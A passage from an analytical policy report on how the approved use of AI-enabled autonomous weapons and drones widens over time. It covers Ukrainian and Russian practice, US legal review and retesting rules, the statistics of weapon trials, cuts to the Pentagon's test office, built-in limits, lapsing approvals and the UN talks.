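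The authorities seem to allow more use of AI now than during the "Terminator" trial, when they reportedly forbade it in the final stage of an attack. The ministry has since certified TFL-1, which is designed to fly that stage. Ukraine was already buying drones with AI features in 2024, so the ban may have covered only software that chose targets. No public order records who lifted or narrowed the ban, or who allowed the trial.

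### What Russian drones reveal about Russian decisions

Russia has no known public rule that matches the US clause on modified weapons, and analysts infer most of its practice from captured drones. Technicians found that several later V2U drones lacked the modem that earlier ones had. Removing it was probably a design or production decision rather than one crew's improvisation, which would mean that someone above the crews accepted that nobody could call these drones off.

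In the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia, the software's developers and the drones' operators seem to have settled the kind of target and the general area between them before take-off. The investigators' reported findings don't identify the commander or official who accepted that combination for use in a city.

Crews seem to have more discretion with the Lancet. The evidence is one operator's statement that he could switch on automatic guidance for the final approach, and he may have been acting under standing orders.

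### When does a modification need legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires a separate legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine, Russia and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

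The protocol doesn't define when a modified weapon counts as new. The usual approach, which the ICRC recommends in its guidance, is to review a weapon again when a modification alters its function. Software that lets a piloted drone pick a truck by itself clearly alters the drone's function, because it changes who or what chooses the target, while new batteries that add ten minutes of flight probably don't.

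The harder cases lie in between. If retraining leads the same drone to attack tractors as well as tanks, its function is unchanged on paper, but a lawyer may no longer be able to conclude that a unit can direct it at lawful targets. The word "method" in Article 36 covers the way a force uses a weapon, so an order that moves a drone from empty countryside to a town, or switches on a search mode that was already installed, could require legal review even if engineers change nothing.

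US policy is more explicit than the treaty about changes to the weapon. The 2012 directive required legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the 2023 version specifies that the military services must review the acquisition, procurement or "modification" of these weapons, even those exempt from senior review. But a change in a crew's habits would hardly count as a modification, and no engineer or buyer would submit it for legal review.

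Legal review also has a narrower purpose than senior review. A lawyer can find a weapon lawful under certain conditions of use, and a commander may still decide those conditions are too hard to guarantee. States don't have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. Russia may have reviewed the V2U, and Ukraine may have reviewed drones that search a grid, but neither review appears to be public.

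Britain combines the legal duty with a broad policy on human involvement. The British government said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. Because this standard depends on context, moving a weapon from the open sea to a crowded coast should prompt officials to reconsider it. But the phrase doesn't specify which changes require a new decision or who makes it. The American directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", lists five kinds of change that do and names the officials who must sign.

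## Does testing keep pace with wider use?

Anyone who approves a wider use of a weapon needs evidence of how it behaves in that use. US rules call for new tests after many kinds of change, but testers may not be able to cover the conditions that matter, and there may not be enough people left to check their work.

### What US rules require after a change

The retesting rules in Directive 3000.09 apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. After a weapon's first operational test, the Department of Defense requires:

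- regression testing after any change, to check that the weapon's critical safety features still work as well as before
- extra tests for each new or revised "operating state", meaning the weapon's status at a given moment, such as searching or locked on
- possibly a new operational test of the whole weapon, if the change affects how it moves from one state to another

A hypothetical drone has four states: piloted flight, cruise, target lock and final dive. Engineers then add a fifth, in which the drone searches for targets by itself. A regression test would check, for example, that the pilot can still cancel an attack, but not whether the drone searches well, so the new state needs its own tests. Even those could miss a problem in the moves between states. Four states allow up to 4 × 3 = 12 such moves and five allow up to 20, so the new state adds up to eight. In one of these, the drone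 switches from target lock to search because a truck has disappeared behind a tree, and it might then pick a different truck.

These tests depend on a change inside the weapon. If a commander only extends a gun's permitted hours into the night, its software may go through the same states as before. In that case, only the service's monitoring can prompt a new test.

The directive sets no number of trials and no maximum failure rate. Its goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it specifies doesn't mean never firing in order to avoid all risk. Officials have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

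Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. Quick reprogramming makes mistakes easier to fix, but it also makes frequent changes likely, and each change needs retesting. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts military hardware, which armed forces buy over decades, with software, which is patched every few weeks or months, and AI models, which engineers can update within hours. If a maker released a new model every week, running 300 live trials on each would mean 15,600 trials a year. In practice, testers have to carry over some results from earlier versions. That is reasonable if engineers have changed only the radio, but harder to defend if they have retrained the network that recognises targets.

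### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose a weapon fails in a share *p* of attacks, and each attack is independent of the others. The chance of *n* attacks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials to make that chance 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05.$$

For a failure rate of 1%, this takes 299 trials, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. A useful approximation is $n \approx 3/p$.

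| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if one does. In the Ukrainian defence ministry's trial of automatic guidance, each maker had at most three attempts. At the same confidence level, three hits would rule out only failure rates of about 63% or more. That may be enough to eliminate the worst products, but not to show that a product rarely fails.

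The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If ten drones with the same software attack the same truck on the same afternoon, and the low sun causes an error in one, it will probably cause the same error in the others. The ten flights may then provide little more evidence than one.

The most important assumption for widening is that the trials resemble the later use. Suppose that software picks the wrong object in 0.2% of attacks by day and 10% of attacks by night. There is a 55% chance that 300 daylight trials would produce no errors at all, which would seem to put the error rate below 1%. If a unit then makes a fifth of its attacks at night, the true rate is

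$$0.8 \times 0.2\% + 0.2 \times 10\% \approx 2.2\%.$$

The statistics were accurate for daylight. Another 3,000 daylight trials would make that estimate more precise but would not measure performance at night. Likewise, a long record of success in one use is poor evidence of how a weapon will perform in a different one. The Patriot's record against missiles in 1991, for example, was poor evidence that it would recognise friendly aircraft in 2003.

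### Too many combinations to test

The number of combinations to test grows quickly as conditions are added. Five types of target, four backgrounds, three light levels and three levels of jamming make 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations. Adding a factor with four values, such as the season, makes 720. To run 300 trials in each combination, testers would need 54,000 trials for 180 combinations and 216,000 for 720. If they spread only 300 trials over all 720, at least 420 combinations would get none.

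Testers can do much better than this by choosing the combinations carefully. In the 180-combination case, 20 trials are enough to include every pair of values at least once. For example, every target appears in every light, and every background appears with every level of jamming. Statisticians call such a plan a covering array. It needs at least 20 trials because five targets and four backgrounds make 20 pairs, and each trial covers only one of them. Adding the season quadruples the number of combinations but doesn't have to add any trials.

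Such a plan is good at finding faults that two conditions reliably cause together, but weaker at finding faults that need three. The software might recognise tanks in snow and tanks at dusk, but not tanks in snow at dusk. The 180-combination case contains 201 possible triples of values, and 20 trials can include at most 80 of them. A covering array also gives no useful failure rate for any one pair. If the software fails one time in ten with a particular target in a particular light, a single trial of that pair will miss the fault 90% of the time.

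Testers can infer more from trials if they know something about how the weapon works. If a drone gets steadily worse at recognizing targets as the light fades, trials at several light levels support an estimate for the levels in between, but not for complete darkness. Estimating performance in darkness is particularly unreliable if the drone then switches to a thermal camera, which produces a different kind of image.

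Simulation could supply all 216,000 trials, and under the directive, testers are to use it for software changes whenever feasible. But if the simulated snow lacks the glare that confuses the real camera, adding runs won't correct the error, because every run shares it. Testers still need live trials to check the simulator, especially where the new use differs most from the old.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers don't have to list every possible behaviour in advance, but they need limits on the range of behaviour that are clear enough for a sample to represent the whole. The paper reviews 240 testing practices for AI agents that help run military operations, not for weapons, and some of its concerns, such as software that accumulates memories from one week to the next, may not apply to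 a simple attack drone. It concludes that broad claims about such agents lack support, while narrower ones, tied to a bounded mission, can still be justified. This probably holds for weapons too. For a drone that searches for targets, a few hundred trials could support the claim that its software recognises two particular models of tank in open fields by day, but the claim that it recognises tanks in general is too broad to test properly.

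### How decoys make old results stale

The reasoning above assumes that the conditions are fixed, but in war the enemy chooses some of them and has good reason to look for a combination that the testers missed.

Suppose a weapon fails every time in one of the 180 combinations and never in the others. If all the combinations are equally common, its average failure rate is only about 0.6%, and 300 trials in randomly chosen combinations would have a 19% chance of missing the bad one. Once the enemy discovers that combination, perhaps by accident, its units can create those conditions whenever they expect an attack. The failure rate could then approach 100%, even though the weapon is unchanged.

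Decoys work in a similar way. Recognition software identifies a tank by learned features that usually go with one, such as outline, texture and perhaps heat. The enemy can build a decoy that has those features, or alter a real tank so that it lacks some of them. Either way, the features are a less reliable sign of a tank than they were in the test images.

The number of decoys matters as well as their quality. In the invented figures below, the software flags 90% of real vehicles in every case, or 18 out of 20.

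| Situation | Decoys present | Share of decoys flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flagged objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the trial | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 97% |
| More decoys of the same kind | 60 | 10% | 6 | 75% |
| More decoys of a better kind | 60 | 40% | 24 | 43% |

In the middle row, the software is as good as it was in the trial, and the trial measured it correctly. But the proportion of flagged objects that are real targets also depends on what the enemy has put in the field, so a report that the software was "97% accurate" would have become badly misleading.

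An attack on an inflatable tank wastes a drone but usually hurts nobody. Changing the software in response to countermeasures can be more dangerous. If crews disguise real vehicles, as Russian crews have tried to do with painted stripes, engineers may loosen the software's criteria for identifying targets so that it still detects the vehicles. The software may then also mistake tractors and civilian trucks for military vehicles. A retest that counts only how many disguised vehicles the new version finds would show an improvement but miss these errors.

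The directive lists jamming and decoys among the causes of failure and requires tests against "adaptive adversaries". Testers can try the weapon against decoys of their own before it meets the enemy's, but they can't test it against a trick that nobody has thought of yet. A result from a war a year ago, or from another front, therefore deserves less confidence than its sample size suggests.

### Fewer people to check the tests

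The services carry out most of this testing themselves. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, sets standards, approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides how much retesting some changes need. Congress set the office up in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to an August 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

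Hegseth cut the office sharply on 27 May 2025. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. He justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

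Counts of the earlier staff differ. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The letter from members of Congress cites the same audit as showing a fall from 126 to 30, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half its civilian staff, then recovered part of the loss. The recovery was uneven across the office, and the land warfare group, which fell from 19 posts to four, had regained only one by January.

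The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. Staffing fell by a larger share. Dividing programmes by authorised civilian posts gives about 3.0 per post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026, though this is a rough measure because some posts are administrative. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that the end of one contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They thought the cuts raised the risk that units would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

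That last point is the judgment of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. GAO measured the office's capacity rather than the quality of the weapons, and it also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The Pentagon's testing also had problems that more staff in this office would not have solved. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that, according to an earlier audit, policies for most major weapons largely failed to require involving testers early, testing repeatedly and getting continuous feedback from users.

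The wording of the cuts, though, may leave the retesting of autonomous weapons unprotected. Hegseth told the office to eliminate any "non-statutory" functions, meaning those that no law requires. Under Directive 3000.09, which is department policy and not law, new operating states are to be retested "as directed by the DOT&E". Some of the office's duties under the directive, such as overseeing tests of major programmes, are also required by law, but ordering a retest of a small drone after a software update may not be. If the office gave up that function, the services would still have to test weapons it doesn't oversee, but a service that wants its drone in use quickly would decide for itself how much retesting is enough.

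Weapons bought through faster routes are the most at risk of missing tests. The office's staff worried that the services could use one such route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some operational tests. By February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, according to the letter from members of Congress, citing GAO.

Outsiders have lost information too. The members of Congress wrote that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Those reports have been one of the few public sources on how weapons performed after a change, such as the Phalanx's move to land.

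### Ten projects out of more than 300

For its October 2026 survey of AI projects, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one selected project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance data and supporting decisions.

Most of the ten respondents had taken at least initial steps to apply the department's six principles for responsible AI. But KJZZ reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with those principles, and that three did not know about monitoring after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

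The six teams that identified a risk are not necessarily the worrying ones, since they have at least looked for it. The other four may have found nothing because their project is safe, it is at an early stage, or nobody has looked hard. "Don't know" also doesn't mean "no". Still, if nobody monitors a weapon in use, nobody is likely to notice when its surroundings have changed enough to need new tests, and the directive's rules for that case can't work.

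The survey shows that some projects have these gaps, but the sample is too small to show how common they are. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GAO instead selected them from more than 300 projects, so the percentages can't be generalized to the rest.

The state of the central office responsible for these principles is more solid evidence because it doesn't depend on a sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April. A council that was supposed to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told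 GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months.

In a January speech, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous for the United States than "the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. Owen Daniels of the research centre CSET rejected that trade-off. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations, since good testing helps crews learn what a system can and can't do.

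### When is a repeat review unnecessary?

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 applies the same priority to counter-drone systems. It covers jammers and sensors as well as guns and missiles, and its main aim is to protect bases from drones. According to ExecutiveGov, approvers must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. They must also use test results that another service or agency has already accepted, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need.

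The memo bars a repeat safety review only when the system, configuration and use case are all the same, according to the department's press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This restriction is narrower than short summaries suggest. Even when all three match, a service can repeat the review if a material change creates a new risk.

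There is a good case for this rule. If the Army has already reviewed a gun, a second review by the Air Force for the same role will rarely find anything new, and it occupies scarce experts who could be testing something else. Delay can also get people hurt if a drone gets through while a base waits for paperwork. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Because the test office is half its former size, avoiding duplicate reviews might also leave more time for testing in the new conditions that need it most.

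The difficulty is recognising a material change. A safety review is often meant to find out whether a change has created a new risk, but under the memo, someone has to believe that it has before the review can take place. A quick preliminary check could solve this for obvious cases, such as a new warhead or radar. It would work less well for a retrained recognition network, because nobody can predict the network's new errors from a description of the update.

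Whether a new use triggers a new review also depends, as with senior approvals, on how broadly officials word the "use case". A use case of "defence of a base against small drones" could cover all 180 combinations in the earlier example, even if testers tried only 20 of them. A second base with more fog, more birds and a civilian airport next door would then have the same system, configuration and use case on paper. If the approval instead read "defence by day, outside controlled airspace, with one supervisor per gun", the second base would need a new review. When attackers switch to a new kind of drone, the weapon itself does not change, so the people who manage its configuration may have no reason to report the switch.

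The paperwork also makes it easier to approve a request than to reject it. An official who rejects one must send the task force a signed explanation, and the requester must notify Hegseth's office if no answer comes within 30 days. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Commanders are supposed to weigh the risk of using a weapon too, but the public descriptions of the memo mention no signed explanation for deciding that a change is immaterial. An unsure official can therefore avoid trouble by calling a change immaterial. The corrected version of 5 November, as Vincent describes it, changed who coordinates the legal reviews but kept this imbalance.

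Interim approvals could be a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because they let a unit start using a weapon in the conditions that testers have covered while further trials continue. Their value depends on what happens when they expire. If a base has used a gun against ten drones in six months without a mistake, the earlier formula rules out only error rates of about 26% or more. That is weak evidence for making the approval permanent, though a crew that has seen the gun work ten times may find it convincing.

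### Combat as a form of testing

Ukraine's armed forces learn a great deal about their drones by using them. Combat is in some respects a better test than any trial, because the jamming is real, the targets try to escape, and a unit can tell a maker within days that a new version doesn't work. Sofia and colleagues cite the war as evidence that quick software changes can affect battlefield results within months.

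The Pentagon officials leading Project Agincourt count combat performance among the grounds for expanding a system. They also wrote in a letter that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", MeriTalk reports. The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing.

Units in combat quickly notice when a weapon starts missing more often. If a new Russian countermeasure cuts a drone's hit rate from 75% to 50%, a unit that flies 100 attacks will see about 25 fewer hits and complain. Combat has this advantage over a test range, where the decoys may be a year out of date.

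Use at the front is much worse at revealing attacks on the wrong target. If an update raises the share of such attacks from 0.5% to 2%, a unit makes one or two more mistakes in every 100 attacks, and perhaps nobody traces them. Testers on a range know which object the drone was supposed to attack, but at the front a burning truck can look like a success even if the pilot marked a different truck.

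Crews also choose when to fly. They may keep a drone on the ground in fog because they know it performs badly, so the record doesn't cover fog. A commander who later orders flights in fog because of the unit's excellent results is relying on results from other weather. A count of verified hits omits the number of launches, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it alone.

Frequent software updates leave less evidence about each version. Suppose a unit makes 25 attacks a week for 12 weeks without a known error, while the maker releases a new version every week. All 300 attacks together would rule out error rates of about 1% or more, but the 25 made with each version rule out only rates of about 11% or more. Engineers may have good grounds to combine the results if the versions differ only slightly. But the fast updates that make combat feedback so valuable also make it harder to count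 all 300 attacks as evidence about the current version.

Controlled trials can fill part of this gap, and the Ukrainian defence ministry's trial of guidance systems suggests that the ministry doesn't rely on combat alone for testing. Software that chooses its own targets needs a different trial, one that includes objects it must not attack. Testers on a range can park an empty ambulance near a target tank and count how often the software picks the ambulance. A unit at the front can't run that test safely, and would learn how often the software makes this mistake only by hitting real ambulances.

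## How could widening be kept within what has been approved and tested?

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which it can fly safely. Aircraft makers deliberately widen this envelope when they test a new design, with test pilots starting well inside the predicted limits and working outwards. Before each step, engineers write down the measurements they expect. The pilot then flies slightly faster, and the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction before anyone goes faster still.

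The prediction matters because of dangers like flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing within seconds. As an aircraft approaches flutter, small vibrations usually take longer to die away, so engineers measure this damping at each speed. Suppose they predict damping of 5% at 400 knots, 4% at 420 and 3% at 440. If they measure only 3.2% at 420, the pilot doesn't go on to 440 until they know why their model was wrong, even though nothing has happened to the aircraft yet. Airline pilots later get a speed limit below the fastest speed test pilots have flown, so authorised use stays within tested use, with some margin.

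### What carries over to weapons

A weapons programme could copy much of this. If a force wants drones to lock on from 1 km instead of 500 metres, testers could add 100 metres at a time and measure how closely the next-best match in the picture resembles the marked truck. If the two become hard to tell apart at a shorter range than predicted, testers can stop before a drone attacks the wrong truck. Without a written prediction and a stop rule, testers may take a run of hits as a reason to continue.

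The comparison with flight testing breaks down because enemies adapt. An aircraft that is safe at 420 knots this year will still be safe at that speed next year unless someone modifies it or it wears out, but a drone that recognised tanks last year may fail against new decoys. Testers therefore have to repeat old tests as well as add new ones. A drone can also pass tests in two conditions and fail abruptly in a condition between them, and a jammed drone can't send back measurements as a test aircraft does.

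*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar step-by-step approach to AI that controls satellites. Before it flies, the AI has to meet set criteria in simple simulations, then in detailed ones, then on the satellite's own processor, and then while connected to real sensors and motors. In orbit, a monitor checks for signs that the AI is getting worse, and separate software blocks commands that would break a safety limit.

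The most useful lesson for weapons from Hobbs and colleagues is to test decisions in a loop, so that each decision affects what the software sees next. A recognition network that scores well on recorded images may still turn a drone briefly towards the wrong truck, and the drone may then lose sight of the right one. But they leave perception for later work, and nobody in their case study is trying to fool the satellite. Their method therefore doesn't cover target recognition in war, the hardest part of the problem for a drone that chooses its own targets.

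### Limits built into the weapon

A commander's order limits a weapon only if the crew follows it. Engineers can instead build some limits into the weapon, so that it aborts when a timer runs out, it leaves a set area, or it finds nothing on its target list.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes a Cold War example, the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the United States introduced in 1979. It released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine, and its software ignored surface ships. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The surroundings therefore provided much of the protection against hitting the wrong target that would otherwise have depended on a human decision.

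Such limits were not enough to get LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for hunting missile launchers, into service. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its target library. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes that it passed its tests but that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let an operator step in, but also added cost and new weaknesses. Work is defending the Pentagon's record, but officials did refuse to widen use in this case after successful trials.

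The chance of a mistake rises with the size of the search area. Suppose there is one civilian vehicle per square mile that resembles a launcher, and the software mistakes 1% of these vehicles for launchers. The chance that it flags at least one is 46% in 62 square miles and about 6% in six. LOCAAS could search a larger area when its target was closer, because it had more fuel left. If fuel is the only limit, a crew that launches from nearer the target widens the search area without intending to.

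A time limit is the easiest to enforce, because a clock works without a radio signal. An area limit requires the drone to measure its position, which jamming makes harder. If that measurement could be off by 400 metres, planners have to draw the permitted box 400 metres inside the real boundary. For a square 2 km across, that leaves only 36% of the area. A tank can also escape by driving out of the box.

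A limit on target class is much weaker, because the software that must apply it may misidentify the target. Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, distinguish physical limits, such as a geographic boundary, from checks on whether a decision makes sense. They built such checks for search-and-rescue drones. When AI proposes where to look next for a lost hiker, a separate model estimates how likely the hiker is to be there, and doubtful plans go to a person.

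Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues note that safety standards for physical limits are mature, but that there is no comparable guidance for checks on decisions. A weapon could also have an independent check, such as a second sensor that must confirm the target before an attack. But a jammed drone would then have to abandon the attack in doubtful cases.

How well a built-in limit holds also depends on who can change it. If the crew can redraw the permitted area or extend the timer on a tablet, the limit depends on their obedience, as an order would. If only the maker can change it, a unit may be stuck with limits drawn for last month's front line. One compromise is to let crews tighten a limit freely but require a second officer's code to loosen it. This is likely to fail under pressure, when crews start sharing the code.

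### Approvals that lapse

An approval can end on a set date or as soon as any of a list of changes occurs. The US directive lists kinds of change that can require a new review, but someone has to judge whether a change is substantial. A stricter approval would specify in advance which changes end it. For the invented base with four guns, it might read: "valid for 90 days, for rockets and drones, by day, with one supervisor per gun, and void if any of these changes or if the maker retrains the recognition software."

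The list covers changes that people can foresee and notice, while the date forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change, for instance when the enemy has gradually switched to quieter drones. An approval could also expire after a set number of attacks, which would suit weapons that units use heavily for a few weeks and then store.

Approvals that expire take up reviewers' time. If a force has 40 approvals that each last 90 days, it must decide about 160 renewals a year. A small staff could easily start signing renewals without checking them, and each unchecked renewal would make the next easier to sign. Reviewers can reduce this risk by checking every renewal against the original tests rather than the previous renewal, and by having approvals end automatically if nobody acts. The interim approvals under Hegseth's counter-drone memo will need rules like these to keep them from becoming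 permanent by habit.

If a weapon must stop working altogether when its approval expires, a commander under attack will press hard for an extension. Letting the approval lapse would be easier if the weapon returned to its previous, narrower use. For example, a drone that has lost permission to search for trucks could still attack one that its pilot has marked.

### Comparing use with orders

Logs of how weapons are used could reveal a habit that no one has approved. A log for the four guns would record when each was in automatic mode, which software it ran and who was supervising it. A simple program could then compare these entries with the order and report that one person had been supervising all four guns since Tuesday.

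Attack drones are harder to monitor because they usually destroy themselves. But the ground station can record the software version, permitted area, time limit and target class before each launch. These records would show whether the crew launched the drone within its authorised limits, though not what the drone did after losing its link. They would also include launches that hit nothing, which counts of verified hits leave out.

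Logs take time to keep, and an enemy who captures them can learn how a unit works. They are also useless if nobody reads them, or if the only reader is an officer who gains from a high hit rate. Crews who expect punishment for every irregularity may leave entries out, so rewarding complete logs may work better. Under Ukraine's points scheme, units already upload video to earn equipment, and the defence ministry could require a complete launch record before awarding the points.

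*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system: an independent registry of AI systems of all kinds, each tied to a person or organisation that answers for it. Its section on defence proposes that a force register each autonomous system with the exact state of its software, and that the legal review apply only to that state. Later checks would compare the system in the field with the registered version. If someone had updated or retrained the system without permission, it would lose some or all of its authority to act.

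The mission plan would also become machine-readable rules that fix the area, period and classes of target. Dedicated hardware would check these rules before the system acts, and the system's authority to act would end at those limits even if it had lost contact. The system would record each decision and which officer approved the plan.

A digital fingerprint that covers a network's stored numbers would reveal retraining, which the US directive doesn't clearly count as a change. But the fingerprint changes just as much when an engineer corrects a spelling mistake on a menu as when the drone learns to attack a new kind of vehicle, so someone still has to decide which changes matter.

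The proposal is also untested in combat. Blycha and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They list testing with real data as an open question.

Applying the measures to the invented base shows how much each would miss on its own.

| Change at the base | Built-in limits | Approval that can lapse | Use log | Software registry |
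|---|---|---|---|---|
| New software recognises drones | Block it if the target list is locked | Lapses if new targets are on the list | Records the new target type | Detects it |
| Automatic fire at night | Block it if the gun has a time lock | Lapses if night use is on the list | Records it | Misses it |
| One supervisor for four guns | Block it if each gun needs its own supervisor's login | Lapses if someone reports it | Records it if supervisors log in | Misses it |
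| Enemy drones that look like birds | Miss it | Comes up for review at the expiry date | May show more missed targets | Misses it |

### Agreeing on changes in advance

If makers update a weapon's software every week, a full review of each version is unrealistic. US medical regulators face a similar problem with AI that reads scans or monitors patients. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could bring. The maker then doesn't have to apply again for an update that follows the plan, but a change outside the plan may need a new application.

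The plan for a drone might let engineers retrain its software on new pictures of two approved tank models. Each new version would have to recognise the tanks at least as well as the approved version did, without mistaking ambulances or tractors for tanks more often. The plan would not allow a third type of target, a larger search area or a new mode in which the drone looks for targets after losing its link.

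Makers of medical devices often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. As a further safeguard, the 2022 law requires them to compare it with the version that regulators cleared, not one that its maker later changed under a plan. The US directive applies a similar principle to weapons that need senior review.

Advance plans take more work at the start, and a plan that permits "improvements in target recognition" would permit almost anything. Tests also let some bad updates through. If engineers produce ten bad updates in a year and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one reaches the front. Reusing the same test pictures makes this worse, because engineers gradually tune the software to them. Unlike medical scanners, weapons face an enemy who tries to deceive them, so a military plan would need fresh decoys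 in its tests and a rule suspending the plan when the enemy introduces a trick that the tests don't cover.

### What the UN talks propose

Some of these limits have appeared in drafts at the UN. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an earlier report by their expert group called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

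The group's more detailed draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), says that states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage autonomously, and the number, duration and geographical scope of those engagements. They should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. It should be possible to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself. A cap on engagements also limits how often a weapon can repeat the same mistake.

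Two provisions in the draft deal with widening. The first says states should make sure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, including through learning during a mission. It doesn't stop a commander from enlarging the box the weapon operates in. The second says states should review modifications that significantly affect how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, or its expected effects, but it leaves states to decide what is significant.

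The group adopted a final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026, after late changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and says that Washington sought flexibility, including on human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. The limits in the December draft therefore show what states were discussing, but not necessarily what they finally agreed.

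By then, 76 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's text, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, and in the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

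The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding agreement was still open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. This process is therefore unlikely to require any state to limit its weapons' targets, area or duration for at least the next two years.

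### Can a country under attack wait?

A country fighting for its survival has a serious objection to these controls, because they take time. Suppose guidance raises a unit's hit rate from 15% to 75%, and the unit makes ten attacks a day. Waiting 30 days for a review would mean 180 fewer hits, and Russian soldiers might kill people whom those strikes would have saved. The enemy might also have changed its jamming by then. The harm from waiting is even clearer in air defence. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, credits interceptor drones with nearly 30% of aerial kills and reports success rates of up to 95% with AI assistance.

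Officials can review a new use of a weapon without stopping it. Within two days, an official could decide, based on a short trial, to let drones attack unmarked targets for 30 days in one evacuated stretch of the front, with a cap on launches and a log of each one. Crews could start almost at once while testers looked for faults. If the results were good, the official could enlarge the area. If nobody renewed the approval, the drones would go back to attacking only marked targets.

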